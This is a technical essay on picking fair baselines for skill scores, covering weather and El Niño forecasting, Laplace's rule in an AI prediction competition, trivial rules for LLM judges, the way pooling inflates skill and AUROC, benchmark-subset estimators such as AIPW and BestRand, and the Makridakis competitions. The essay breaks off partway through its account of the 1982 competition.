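Jolliffe and Stephenson suggest requiring a forecaster to beat the best unskilled forecast. For convex losses such as the Brier score, that forecast is always a constant, because replacing random predictions with their average never raises the expected loss. Beating random guessing is still a useful check that a program works at all, but I would give it no weight as evidence of skill.

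### Climatology, persistence and their combination

Weather forecasters traditionally use two baselines that do better than guessing. Climatology is the long-run average for the place and time of year, and persistence is the no-change forecast in Theil's U. EUMeTrain's *Skill Scores*, a training page for meteorologists, describes the usual reference as a forecast that takes no effort or knowledge to prepare, such as an average from a climate table.

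Which of the two is harder to beat depends on how closely successive values resemble each other. Take a series with a stable mean, a variance of σ² and a correlation of ρ between one value and the next. The expected squared errors are:

| Baseline | Prediction | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Climatology | Mean | σ² |
| Persistence | Last value | 2(1 − ρ)σ² |
| Best linear combination | Mean + ρ × (last value − mean) | (1 − ρ²)σ² |

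Persistence has a lower mean squared error than climatology when ρ, the correlation between successive values, is above 0.5. When ρ is zero, the last value is a random draw, so persistence has twice the error of climatology. When ρ is exactly 0.5, the two baselines tie, but their combination has an error 25% lower than either. At that ρ, a forecaster with an error of 0.8σ² would have 20% skill over climatology, 20% over persistence and −7% over the combination.

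Meteorologists had known about the combination for some 30 years when Murphy (1992), in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, complained that it had hardly affected their practice. They generally agreed that the baseline should be the most accurate naive method, so they should have been using the combination. He warned that many operational weather forecasts would show less skill if they did.

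The 1997–98 El Niño, a very strong warming of the equatorial Pacific, showed how much an evaluation could depend on the choice of trivial predictor. Knaff and Landsea (1997), in *An El Niño–Southern Oscillation Climatology and Persistence (CLIPER) Forecasting Scheme*, had built a regression from past sea temperatures, their recent trends and climatology, without any physics. They meant it as the best possible "no-skill" forecast and expected it to explain up to 41% of the variance three seasons ahead in one region of the Pacific, compared with 17% for persistence.

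*How Much Skill Was There in Forecasting the Very Strong 1997–98 El Niño?* (Landsea and Knaff, 2000) compared twelve models with two baselines, persistence and a regression. Almost all of the models beat persistence. None beat the regression over the whole event at any lead time up to eight months. At longer lead times, only two beat it by more than 5%, and the better one had errors 23% lower at 9–11 months and 12% lower at 12–14 months. This was a single event with seven forecasts per lead time, too few for a meaningful significance test. But *Science* had already run a report headed "Models win big in forecasting El Niño", based on an analysis of only the onset.

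### What the baseline may use

A fair baseline may use anything the evaluator receives, but nothing from the test outcomes. If the evaluator receives 15 graded answers and the baseline gets none, the skill score mixes the value of the answers with the value of the evaluator. *Foresight Arena* avoids this problem by using the market price at the forecast deadline as its baseline. An agent could look up that price, and one that only repeats it scores zero on the benchmark's main measure, which is the baseline's Brier score minus the agent's. The same agent would probably look skilful if the baseline were a constant forecast of 0.5.

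Giving the baseline too much information is also unfair. The US National Hurricane Center compares its storm-track forecasts with CLIPER5, a regression on climatology and persistence. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) explain in the Center's *Forecast Verification Report* for 2025 that CLIPER5 has substantially lower errors when it starts from the positions and motions that analysts reconstruct after the storm. The forecasters didn't have those data, so the Center runs the baseline on what was available at the time.

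Park and colleagues also broke the rule by using the mean of the test scores as the baseline. With n independent test cases, that mean has an expected squared error of (n − 1)/n times the variance, compared with (n + 1)/n times for the mean of n other cases. With 10 test cases, an evaluator whose mean squared error equals the variance would have a skill of −11% against the test mean and 9% against the mean of 10 other cases.

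Shan and colleagues give an example where a breach would matter even with hundreds of cases. They estimated the accuracy of systems on 277 competition cases before seeing any graded answers:

| Estimate | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Constant 0.5 | 0.197 |
| Average accuracy on other public benchmarks | 0.199 |
| The system's own level on other public benchmarks | 0.203 |
| Claude's estimate | 0.168 |
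| The system's level plus the benchmark's level | 0.143 |

The estimate in the last row beats Claude's, but it isn't a fair baseline before the first answer, because it takes the benchmark's level from other systems' answers on that benchmark, which nobody has yet. It could be fair later, since AIMS lets a program see the answers it has revealed for every sampled system, and a baseline could pool those answers too.

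Claude's estimate has a 27% lower mean squared error than the constant. Shan and colleagues also express the estimate's value as the number of graded answers from the system itself that would give an equally accurate estimate. That number is four on these cases (90% interval 0 to 10) and eight on 400 cases from benchmarks that they downloaded after the competition. It is easier to interpret than a percentage because a developer can compare it directly with the cost of running a few questions.

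### Laplace's rule in the prediction competition

For the Predictive AI Evaluation Competition, which reveals up to 31 of a system's answers, Ergun and colleagues entered a program of 7,754 bytes that doesn't read the questions. From 17.7 million public responses, they calculated an average success rate for each of 301 models and an overall average of 0.507 for the rest, giving each benchmark equal weight. The program starts from the relevant average, m. After n revealed answers, k of them correct, it predicts

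(k + 2m) / (n + 2)

so the average counts for as much as two answers. The entry scored 0.1885 in its only online run, 24.6% below the constant's 0.25.

But the constant does not use the revealed answers, which a fair baseline may use. Setting m to 0.5 in the formula gives (k + 1)/(n + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession. It predicts 1/2 before any answers, 2/3 if the first answer is correct and 4/5 if the first three are all correct. It needs no public data, and it resembles the meteorologists' combination because it is a weighted average of a fixed starting value and the success rate so far.

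Ergun and colleagues ran both versions on identical answers from 79 public cases, with eight random splits of each. They recalculated m without the benchmark being tested or its close relatives. Shan and colleagues likewise compared their predictor, which includes Claude's estimates, with Laplace's rule in 90 simulated competition runs. Skill over the two baselines comes out as follows:

| Test | Predictor | Score | Skill over 0.5 | Skill over Laplace |
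|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public cases | Laplace's rule | 0.19957 | 20.2% | 0% |
| Public cases | Ergun and colleagues | 0.20025 | 19.9% | −0.3% |
| Simulated runs | Laplace's rule | 0.2020 | 19.2% | 0% |
| Simulated runs | Shan and colleagues | 0.1924 | 23.0% | 4.8% |
| Online run | Ergun and colleagues | 0.1885 | 24.6% | Unknown |

The fitted averages didn't help on the public cases, as Ergun and colleagues acknowledge. Before the first answer, the averages scored 0.2531, slightly worse than the constant, and after 31 answers the two versions differed by about 0.00001. Ergun and colleagues attribute the program's performance to how quickly it moves away from its starting assumption.

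The test is less informative about the averages for individual models. In 46 of the 79 cases, the program had to fall back on the overall average because the related benchmarks were left out, and that average is close to 0.5 anyway. The program had also been tuned on these cases. Its skill over Laplace's rule in the online run is unknown because nobody ran the rule on the same hidden cases.

Shan and colleagues' predictor has some skill over Laplace's rule, but simply counting correct answers achieves about five-sixths of its improvement over the constant. They used the simulated benchmarks during development, so the 4.8% may be too high. The advantage is largest before the first answer, when Laplace's rule can only predict 0.5. At that point the predictor scores 0.216 against the rule's 0.250, a skill of 14%.

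Laplace's rule isn't always the stronger baseline. If a system's true success rate is p, the rule's expected Brier score after n random answers is

p(1 − p) + [n p(1 − p) + (1 − 2p)²] / (n + 2)²

For a system that succeeds 90% of the time, the rule's expected squared error after one answer is 0.171, far better than the constant's 0.25. For a system that succeeds 60% of the time, it is 0.271, and the rule needs more than 20 answers to beat the constant. The rule's advantage of about 20% in both tests must therefore come from systems with success rates far from 50%.

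### Trivial rules for judges

For a language model that picks the better of two answers, the trivial rules are different. One is a coin toss, which is right half the time if every pair has one correct choice. Others are to always choose the longer answer or always choose the one shown first. For a judge that labels answers one at a time, the corresponding rule is to always give the more common label.

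*CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports on a judge that beats one of these rules but only ties with another. CLM, an openly available decision model, was right on 58.1% of the items in one test, with an interval from 56.2% to 59.9%. This is significantly better than a coin toss, but always choosing the first answer also scores 58.1%. The scores match because CLM was right on every item where the first answer was correct and wrong on all the others. Its skill is 16% over the coin toss and zero over always choosing the first answer.

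In the same study, the longer-answer rule did worse than chance on every benchmark because the correct answers were more often the shorter ones, so always choosing the shorter answer would have been a harder baseline to beat. Length gives almost no information on two widely used tests of judges. Among pairs whose answers differed clearly in length, *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that the longer answer was preferred in 49.9% of 1,135 pairs from RewardBench and 49.7% of 181 from JudgeBench. Researchers therefore have to measure the strength of a length rule on each dataset.

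Judges often favour longer responses. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, they picked the longer response in roughly 57% to 74% of comparisons on average, depending on the category. In most categories, a majority of the twelve judges favoured longer responses more than the human annotators did. If ties count as half, the accuracy of the longer-answer rule equals the share of comparisons in which humans prefer the longer response, so a study that reports that share has already measured this baseline.

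Splitting the pairs by whether the preferred answer is longer or shorter makes a bias towards long answers easier to see. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) scores reward models, which rate answers during training, separately on the two groups. Always choosing the longer answer scores 100% on the first group and 0% on the second. *CLM-as-a-Judge* makes a similar check. Its reward model chose the longer answer 48.1% of the time overall but only 8.2% of the time when the shorter one was correct, so it was responding to something other than length. CLM's rate fell only from 47.6% to 45.3%.

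Always choosing the more common label is an especially strong baseline when judges check data that is mostly right. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) had language models check BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in which one sentence is supposed to be more acceptable. Human judgments did not support the benchmark's label in 5.5% of pairs, so accepting every label would be right about 94.5% of the time. The models agreed with the human majority on 93.7% to 95.3% of pairs, and a panel of five people did so on 93.4%.

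Measured by agreement, the models look slightly better than people and about as good as a rule that accepts every pair without checking it. A panel of three models flagged only 1.7% of the pairs. Its F1 score, which combines the share of faulty pairs found with the share of flags that are correct, was 0.16, compared with 0.365 for the five people. The rule that accepts every pair finds no faulty ones and scores zero. As with Finley's tornado forecasts, this constant prediction is hard to beat on agreement but useless as a baseline on F1, so its result should be reported beside the judge's on both measures.

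### When the baseline is itself a model

One objection to strong baselines is that they are no longer trivial. The El Niño regression chose among 14 possible predictors and drew on 45 years of data, so a forecaster who loses to it may still know a good deal. Landsea and Knaff reply that the regression only reproduces how past events typically developed, and that 72% of its equations use two predictors or fewer. They add that readers who reject the "no-skill" label still have to explain why models that cost much more lost to it. The second argument seems stronger because it doesn't depend on how "skill" is defined.

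The National Hurricane Center has faced the opposite complaint, that CLIPER5 is too weak and that an average of several forecasting models would be a better baseline. Cangialosi and colleagues defend CLIPER5 as a measure of how difficult a season was. From 1990 to 2009, its errors explained 67% of the variation in the yearly average error of the official 24-hour track forecasts, but only 23% at 120 hours. It is also easy to run on old storms, which makes it useful for comparing decades.

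It makes sense to report several baselines, from weak to strong, because they can be useful for different purposes. In 2025 the Center's Atlantic track forecasts had 52% to 72% skill over CLIPER5, depending on the lead time. They also did better than the combined forecasts of several models, but Google DeepMind's ensemble was slightly more accurate than the Center from 12 to 72 hours ahead. The comparison with CLIPER5 is much more useful for studying long-term progress than for deciding whether to trust the Center's forecasts.

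*Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) compares a learned evaluator with increasingly complex baselines: simple averages, an evaluator with only one ability per model, and a separate linear regression for every task. Each method predicts a model's accuracy on 112 tasks from a sample of its answers to other tasks. The learned evaluator represents each model by several abilities and chooses informative questions to ask. Its absolute error was less than 7 points after 16 answers. With answers to 1,024 questions chosen in advance, the regressions became more accurate than the evaluator.

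They call the regression "strong and somewhat privileged" because it trains for each target task, while the evaluator learns general abilities. But both learn from the same training models' answers, so the regression satisfies the information rule. The evaluator's method for choosing questions also takes the target tasks into account, so the regression is less privileged than it sounds. The result suggests using the evaluator when answers are hard to get and the regression when they are plentiful.

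Harder baselines leave smaller differences to detect, so they require more data. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that detecting a true advantage of 0.02 in Brier score over the market price takes about 350 resolved questions, and that an advantage of 0.01 takes about four times as many. A small study may be able to show only that its evaluator beats a constant, and researchers can report that limit.

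When there are several baselines, researchers also need to name the main one before they see the test results. Otherwise they can choose whichever makes the evaluator look best. Picking the baseline with the lowest test loss is unfair to the evaluator, because the winner among several similar baselines probably owes part of its low loss to chance. A reasonable procedure is to try the trivial predictors on development cases, with the same loss and information as the evaluator, and commit to the best one. Depending on the study, the candidates might also include the mean of a random sample of questions or a ranking by release date.

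Choosing a baseline in advance doesn't help if the baseline is too weak. *CLM-as-a-Judge* preregistered a test of CLM against a coin toss, and CLM passed. But according to the paper, the comparison that mattered was with a predictor that always gives the same answer, and CLM did not improve on it.

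## How the choice of tasks and systems creates or removes skill

Even with a well-chosen baseline, the same evaluator can have high skill on one set of test cases and none on another. Mixing easy and hard benchmarks tends to raise its skill. Testing it on systems stronger than the ones it learned from tends to lower its skill, often below zero.

### Skill from pooling different benchmarks

Suppose a system answers 10% of the questions correctly on one benchmark and 90% on another of the same size. A predictor that always predicts the benchmark's success rate has an expected Brier score of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 on both. The success rate over all the questions is 50%, and a baseline that always predicts 0.5 scores 0.25. The predictor's skill is therefore 1 − 0.09/0.25 = 64%, although it can't distinguish between questions from the same benchmark. Its skill is zero on either benchmark alone if the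 baseline is that benchmark's own success rate.

The 64% comes entirely from the difference between the benchmarks. If p is a benchmark's success rate and p̄ is the pooled rate, the pooled baseline's score has two parts:

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p between benchmarks

If two equally sized benchmarks have success rates of 10% and 90%, the variance of the pooled outcomes is 0.25, of which 0.09 is within benchmarks and 0.16 is between them. A predictor that outputs each benchmark's rate removes the between-benchmark part, so its skill is 0.16/0.25, or 64%. If the two rates were 40% and 60%, the same kind of predictor would have a skill of only 4%.

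Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, made this argument about weather forecasts by imagining a planet with two small islands where forecasting is impossible, so the best a forecaster can do is draw from each island's long-run distribution of temperatures. They simulated 40,000 days on each island, with an average temperature of +α on one and −α on the other, and scored forecasts of whether the temperature would exceed zero. The skill should have been about zero for every α, but when both islands shared one baseline, the Brier skill score and two other common measures rose as the islands' average temperatures moved further apart. This false skill also hides real differences between models, because when the islands differ greatly, almost any forecast gets a nearly perfect score and a good model scores only slightly better than a mediocre one.

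The effect was large in real forecasts too. Hamill and Juras scored 25 years of January and February rain forecasts for the United States with the equitable threat score, a newer name for Gilbert's chance-corrected score from 1884. The score was about 0.415 when they pooled the whole country, but about 0.28 when they sorted the locations into six groups by how often heavy rain fell and averaged the groups' scores.

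Studies that predict single answers often report AUROC, the chance that a predictor ranks a random success above a random failure. AUROC has no explicit baseline, but pooling inflates it in the same way. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, splits it as follows:

pooled AUROC = λ × AUROC within problems + (1 − λ) × AUROC between problems

Here λ is the share of success-failure pairs in which both attempts are at the same problem. A predictor that uses only the problem gives all attempts at it the same score, so its AUROC within problems is exactly 0.5. If the data contain one attempt per problem, λ is zero, and even a high AUROC can't show that the predictor learned anything from the attempt itself.

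*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with the same numbers as the two benchmarks above. An AI agent attempted two programming tasks ten times each and solved one nine times and the other once. Using each task's failure rate as the prediction for all its runs gives an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 runs and 0.50 within each task. In this example, 18 of the 100 success-failure pairs come from the same task. In the study's large collections of agent runs, more than 99.93% of the pairs compare different tasks or different models, so the AUROC within tasks has almost no effect on the pooled AUROC.

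Developers want to stop runs that are going to fail, and recent monitors for this purpose have reported AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.94. A predictor given only each task's difficulty reached up to 0.945. When runs of the same task were compared, monitors using the early part of a run scored only 0.50 to 0.55. Bulut found the same pattern in mathematical reasoning. A reconstruction of a published probe, which uses a model's internal state after its first four tokens, had an AUROC of 0.849 over all problems but 0.496 between attempts at the same problem. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) reports a milder case. One measure of a model's certainty ranked correct answers above incorrect ones 80.1% of the time when the answers were to different questions and 58.3% of the time when they were to the same question. The pooled figure was 79.9%, close to the figure for different questions, because less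 than 1% of the pairs shared a question.

### A baseline for each benchmark

Hamill and Juras's main remedy is to give each group its own baseline. For AI benchmarks, this baseline predicts each benchmark's success rate for every question in it, and its scores are averaged across benchmarks, weighted by the number of questions. In the example, the baseline's score becomes 0.09 and the predictor's skill becomes zero, as it should.

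The combined skill still depends more on some benchmarks than on others. Suppose an evaluator has 40% skill on a benchmark with a success rate of 50%, and −50% on an equally large one with a success rate of 2%. The baselines score 0.25 and 0.0196, and the evaluator scores 0.15 and 0.0294. Its combined skill is 33% because the second benchmark contributes little to either total, while the plain average of the two skill scores is −5%. Hamill and Juras suggest averaging the separate scores when each group should count according to its size, but warn that such an average may be sensitive to outliers.

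Another remedy is to change the question so that the success rate is the same everywhere. A forecaster can predict whether the temperature exceeds the local median instead of whether it exceeds zero. Similarly, an evaluator could predict whether a system will beat the median system on each benchmark. Hamill and Juras acknowledge that this may not be the question the researcher wanted to answer.

Separate baselines also need enough data, because a success rate calculated from a few test answers has the same unfair advantage as Park and colleagues' test mean. Leaving out the answer being scored fixes this for the Brier score but distorts AUROC. If an agent solves a task six times out of ten, the success rate among the other nine attempts is 5/9 for each success and 6/9 for each failure. This predictor ranks every failure above every success, so its AUROC within the task is zero. Hamill and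 Juras recommend testing any scoring method before trusting it, by scoring the baseline forecast and confirming that the result shows no skill.

The pooled baseline is right when the evaluator's user wouldn't know the average score on each benchmark. When language models forecast scores from descriptions of tests, as in EvalCast, most of the task is telling hard tests from easy ones, so skill gained that way is real. In the Predictive AI Evaluation Competition, Laplace's rule gives the same prediction for all of a system's questions on one benchmark, but its skill over the constant 0.5 is also real, because the system's success rate on that benchmark has to be estimated from a few answers.

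Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues make a similar distinction for agents. Predictions of task difficulty help a developer decide where to spend compute, and in their fixed-budget simulations, allocating compute by task did better than only aborting bad runs. Stopping runs early became worthwhile when the within-task AUROC reached roughly 0.84 to 0.93. A monitor with a pooled AUROC of 0.94 could therefore help allocate compute across tasks but still be useless for deciding whether to stop a run.

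### When new systems are stronger

Differences between systems can also create skill. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026) predicts new models' scores on many benchmarks from their scores on a few, and measures R² against a baseline that always predicts the average of the older training models. Suppose the newer models' scores have the same spread but an average one standard deviation higher. The baseline's mean squared error then doubles, and an evaluator that predicts the new average for every new model has an R² of 50% without distinguishing between any of them.

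More often, stronger systems remove skill. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) tested 11 methods that estimate a new model's accuracy on a full benchmark from its answers to 50 questions and old models' answers to every question. It used 19 benchmarks with results from 83 to 448 models each (the main text puts the minimum at 84). The baseline was the sample mean, the share of correct answers among 50 randomly chosen questions, which needs no data from other models.

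In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues assigned 75% of the models at random to the old group and the rest to the new group. In the other, the old models were the weakest 50% on each benchmark and the new ones the strongest 30%. They repeated each experiment 100 times. The table gives the average error in percentage points and the change from the sample mean.

| Method | Error, similar models | Change | Error, stronger models | Change |
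|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample mean | 4.8 | – | 4.6 | – |
| Random questions with ridge regression | 2.9 | −37% | 13.6 | +203% |
| GP-IRT | 3.3 | −30% | 4.7 | +5% |
| Anchor points, weighted | 4.9 | +4% | 5.6 | +22% |
| AIPW | 3.3 | −30% | 4.0 | −13% |

The changes are averages over the 19 benchmarks, so they don't exactly match the ratios of the errors. Ridge regression is a linear regression that penalises large coefficients. GP-IRT builds on a model from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker. Anchor points are questions chosen to represent clusters of similar ones.

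With similar models, choosing questions at random and fitting a ridge regression cut the error by 37%, more than GP-IRT and most of the other methods that choose questions carefully. With stronger models, the same regression had three times the error of the sample mean, and none of the earlier methods consistently beat the sample mean.

A simplified example with one input helps explain the regression's failure. Suppose the old models' accuracies average 40%, with a standard deviation of 8.5 points, and a sample of 50 questions has a typical sampling error of 6.9 points. Part of any unusually high or low sample score is luck, so the best linear estimate for another model of this kind is

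40 + 0.6 × (sample score − 40)

This reduces the typical error from 6.9 to 5.4 points. But for a new model with a true accuracy of 80%, the formula gives 64% on average, 16 points too low, while the sample mean would typically be off by 5.7 points.

Asking more questions reduces the sample mean's error proportionally much more than the regression's. When the number of questions rose from 50 to 200, the sample mean's error on stronger models fell from 4.6 to 2.0 points, while the regression's fell from 13.6 to 11.1. The regression's error therefore probably doesn't come only from pulling estimates towards the old average. The regression also gives each question its own weight, and weights that suit weak models may not suit strong ones.

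The experiment is also a severe test, because leaving out the models between the weakest half and the strongest 30% guarantees a gap between the two groups. A developer's next model may be only slightly better than the last one, so the regression would probably fail less badly on a typical release. But developers rarely know in advance how large the gap will be.

### How AIPW corrects the sample mean

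The only method in the study that beat the sample mean on average in both experiments was augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW), which Zhang and colleagues adapted from statistics. It works in four steps:

1. Give the new model n random questions from a benchmark of N questions and calculate its sample mean.
2. Fit a ridge regression on those n questions that predicts the new model's result on a question from the old models' results on the same question.
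3. Predict the new model's result on all N questions, including the n that it has already answered.
4. Adjust the sample mean by the difference between the average predictions on the unanswered and the answered questions.

The formula is

estimate = sample mean + (N − n)/N × (average prediction, unanswered − average prediction, answered)

Suppose a model correctly answers 40 of 50 questions sampled from a benchmark of 1,000. The regression's predictions average 0.80 on those 50 questions and 0.76 on the other 950, which suggests that the sample was slightly easier than the full benchmark. The correction is 0.95 × (−0.04) = −0.038, so the estimate is 76.2% instead of 80%.

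AIPW works better for stronger models because it uses the old models only to estimate which questions are easier. The ridge regression in the table treats each old model as one training example, so a stronger model falls outside the range of its data. AIPW's regression treats each question as one training example, and the answered questions are a random sample of the whole benchmark. Adding the same amount to every prediction doesn't change the estimate, because it cancels in the subtraction. If the regression predicts the same value for every question, the estimate is the sample mean.

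AIPW beat the sample mean on 18 of the 19 benchmarks with stronger models, but the gain was modest. AIPW can remove at most a share ρ²/(1 + n/N) of the sample mean's variance, where ρ is the correlation between predicted and actual results on individual questions. On a large benchmark, a correlation of 0.5 would lower the typical error by about 13%, close to the result for stronger models. The 30% reduction seen with similar models would need a correlation of about 0.7. With 200 questions, the average gain on stronger models was only 2%, partly because small benchmarks had few questions left to predict.

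A poor predictor can make a corrected estimate worse than the ordinary one. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), whose method inspired this use of AIPW, analyses deforestation with a deliberately weak predictor. The corrected method needed 40 labelled data points to reach a conclusion that the ordinary method reached with 35.

A developer could also ask more questions. Zhang and colleagues write that the sample mean beats every other method when it has twice as many questions, even with similar models, but their averages support this for stronger models and not for similar ones. For similar models, the sample mean's error with 100 questions is 3.3 points, while ridge regression's error with 50 is 2.9. For stronger models, the error is 3.1 points for the sample mean and 4.0 for AIPW. Doubling the sample is therefore safer for a new model that may be stronger than the old ones, if the developer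 can run the extra questions.

A new model's similarity to the old ones matters as well as its strength. Zhang and colleagues measured similarity by how often a new model gets the same questions right and wrong as the old ones, corrected for chance much as in Cohen's kappa. Almost every method, including AIPW, had larger errors on less similar models, but the sample mean's error showed no clear relation to similarity. On ImageNet, a large set of images to classify, AIPW with 50 questions was more accurate on average than the sample mean with 100, but less accurate for the least similar models.

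### Random subsets and the error that systems share

*Random Is Almost Enough?* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared random subsets with learned methods on 70 benchmarks (44 of text, 16 of text with images and 10 of agent tasks). Each method could use the answers of five models and had to estimate other models' scores from subsets of 2% to 50% of the questions. The table gives the average error in percentage points. The last column is the skill over random subsets, calculated from the errors on all 70 benchmarks.

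| Method | Text | Text and images | Agents | Skill over random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BestRand | 2.92 | 2.87 | 5.43 | 14% |
| ZipBench | 3.23 | 3.19 | 6.01 | 5% |
| Random subset | 3.47 | 3.24 | 6.14 | 0% |
| TinyBenchmarks | 3.65 | 3.40 | 6.27 | −4% |
| Anchor Points | 6.52 | 6.53 | 8.26 | −78% |
| SparseEval (neural network) | 11.87 | 13.67 | 11.74 | −223% |

BestRand is their own method. Of the others, only ZipBench, which its developers designed for small amounts of data, beat random subsets on average. TinyBenchmarks is the same estimator as GP-IRT, which cut the error by 30% in Zhang and colleagues' experiment with similar models. The amount of data probably explains much of the difference, since that experiment used at least 60 old models per benchmark instead of five. Ling and colleagues confirm that the learned methods improve when they have more models to learn from. Their results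 therefore show the risk of fitting an evaluator to very few systems, but they don't show that learned selection never works.

Random subsets usually gave small errors but occasionally gave very large ones. Ling and colleagues explain this by the error that all the systems share. If a subset happens to contain too many easy questions, it makes nearly every system look better than it is. Averaged over M systems, this shared error has a standard deviation of

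s = c(k) × σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M), with c(k) = √((N − k)/(k(N − 1)))

where k is the number of questions in the subset, N is the number in the benchmark, σ is the standard deviation of one system's results over the questions, and ρ is now the correlation between two systems' results. The formula assumes that σ is the same for every system and ρ is the same for every pair, which is only roughly true.

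Take a benchmark of 1,000 questions, a subset of 50 and systems that are right half the time, so σ is 0.5. The shared error in percentage points is:

| Systems, M | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 4.2 |
| 100 | 0.7 | 3.8 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 3.8 |

If the systems' results were unrelated, their errors would cancel out as M increased. In practice, AI models succeed and fail on many of the same questions, which Ling and colleagues attribute to similar designs and overlapping training data. Adding systems shrinks the (1 − ρ)/M part toward zero but leaves the ρ part, which only a larger subset can reduce, through c(k).

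The average absolute error over the systems can't be smaller than the shared error, so with many systems and a ρ of 0.3, it would exceed 7.6 points (twice 3.8) in at least 4.6% of random subsets. A researcher who tests a selection method on 100 systems with a single random subset could easily miss this risk, because all 100 errors come from the same draw of questions. Ling and colleagues drew 10,000 subsets to measure the risk.

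BestRand is meant to avoid the bad draws. It runs five older models on a random pool of questions four times as large as the final subset. It then draws 128 random subsets from the pool and keeps the one on which those models' scores are closest to their scores on the whole pool. Every new system's estimated score is its plain mean on that subset. Like AIPW, BestRand uses older models to check whether a sample is too easy, but it does so before testing the new system instead of correcting the result afterwards. AIPW isn't among the 15 methods that Ling and colleagues compare with BestRand, so it is unclear which works better.

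BestRand lowered the average error by 16% and roughly halved the chance of a large error compared with random subsets, ZipBench and TinyBenchmarks. It can't remove the shared error completely. If the old models explain a fraction R² of the variation in difficulty between questions, the shared error can at best fall to √(1 − R²) of its original size. For example, an R² of 0.75 would halve it.

Ling and colleagues also tested subsets of 20% of the questions on systems unlike those used for fitting. To test on stronger systems, they fitted the methods to models from the lowest-scoring 75% and tested them on the top 25%. To test on newer systems, they fitted the methods only to models released before every test model.

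| Method | Error, stronger systems | Error, newer systems |
|---|---|---|
| BestRand | 1.74 | 1.73 |
| Random subset | 2.02 | 2.01 |
| ZipBench | 2.43 | 2.15 |
| TinyBenchmarks | 2.46 | 2.27 |
| Anchor Points | 5.63 | 8.23 |

ZipBench had a 5% advantage over random subsets, but its error was 20% higher than theirs on stronger systems and 7% higher on newer ones. BestRand kept a 14% advantage in both tests. Its estimate is a plain mean of the new system's own answers, so it has no fitted formula that stops working outside the range of the old systems.

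The shared error matters much less for ranking, because a subset that overstates two systems by 5 points each still puts them in the right order. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) measured the smallest difference in full-benchmark accuracy at which a subset ranks two models correctly at least 80% of the time. With 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, Anchor Points estimated accuracy with larger errors than random sampling but could reliably rank models whose accuracies were closer together. So an evaluator can have negative skill at estimating scores and still be the better choice for ranking.

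Very small subsets are poor at both. With 10 questions from MMLU, an older test of the same kind, two models had to differ by 20 points for random sampling to rank them reliably, and by 12.5 points for TinyBenchmarks. With 500 questions, a difference of 2 points was enough for either method. On three of the four benchmarks in the study, random sampling became competitive with the learned methods at about 250 questions. Similar systems are the hardest to rank. Among 32 models with 8 billion parameters, 51% of the pairs differed by at most 5 points on MMLU-Pro, and no method could reliably rank such pairs from 25 questions. Yauney and colleagues mostly divided the old and new models at random, so the learned methods may do worse on stronger models than these results suggest.

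### Describing and testing the population of cases

A skill score is an estimate for a particular population of cases, so a report should identify that population. It should say how the researchers chose the benchmarks and how much their success rates vary, since that variation determines how much skill pooling can create. It should also give the systems' release dates and range of scores in both the fitting set and the test set. For example, a report of "skill of 37% over the sample mean on 19 benchmarks" should also state that the new models were a random quarter of the same collection.

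If developers will use the evaluator on their next system, researchers should test it both on systems stronger than those used for fitting and on newer ones. These are separate tests, because a recent small model may be weaker than an older large one. The sample mean is a useful baseline in both because it doesn't depend on the old systems. An evaluator that beats it only on a random split may still help fill gaps in existing records, but there is little reason to trust it on a new frontier model.

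One such test isn't enough, because results can vary a lot with the choice of test cases. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), which predicts misalignment from training data, reports a main AUROC of about 0.80 on the five strongest models combined with nine datasets, all left out of the fitting. In 200 random splits that also held out both models and datasets, the AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.90. A single split could therefore have made the same forecaster look mediocre or excellent, so the range belongs beside the main result.

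## How the Makridakis competitions compared forecasting methods

The Makridakis competitions, or M competitions, are business forecasters' best-known comparisons of methods over large collections of cases. The forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis began them at the business school INSEAD. A case is usually one time series, such as a company's monthly sales. Entrants see the early part of each series and forecast the rest, and the organisers score their forecasts alongside those of some trivial predictors.

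| Competition | Data | Compared | Main baselines | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1, 1982 | 1,001 series | 24 methods | Naive 1, Naive 2 | Five, side by side |
| M3, 2000 | 3,003 series | 24 methods | Naive 2 | Five, side by side |
| M4, 2018 | 100,000 series | 61 methods | Naive 2, Comb | Overall weighted average |
| M5, 2020 | 42,840 series of Walmart sales | 5,507 teams | Naive 1, seasonal naive, exponential smoothing | Scaled squared error, weighted by sales |
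| M6, 2022–23 | 100 stocks and funds | 163 teams | Equal probabilities | Ranked probability score, investment returns |

M2, published in 1993, had only 29 series and came to much the same conclusions as M1.

### The 1982 competition

In 1979 Makridakis and Michèle Hibon found that simple methods forecast 111 series at least as accurately as sophisticated ones. Critics blamed Makridakis for poorly applying the Box-Jenkins method, in which an analyst examines each series and chooses a model for it. *The Accuracy of Extrapolation (Time Series) Methods* (Makridakis, Andersen and colleagues, 1982) was a larger study in which experts ran the methods they knew best.

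The 1,001 series came from firms, industries, national accounts and population statistics. The experts fitted their methods only to the earlier values of each series, then forecast the last 6 values of each yearly series (181 series), the last 8 of each quarterly series (203) and the last 18 of each monthly series (617). Box-Jenkins took more than an hour per series, so its analyst covered only 111 of them. The experts running two other methods also covered only 111.

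Makridakis and colleagues printed five measures side by side:

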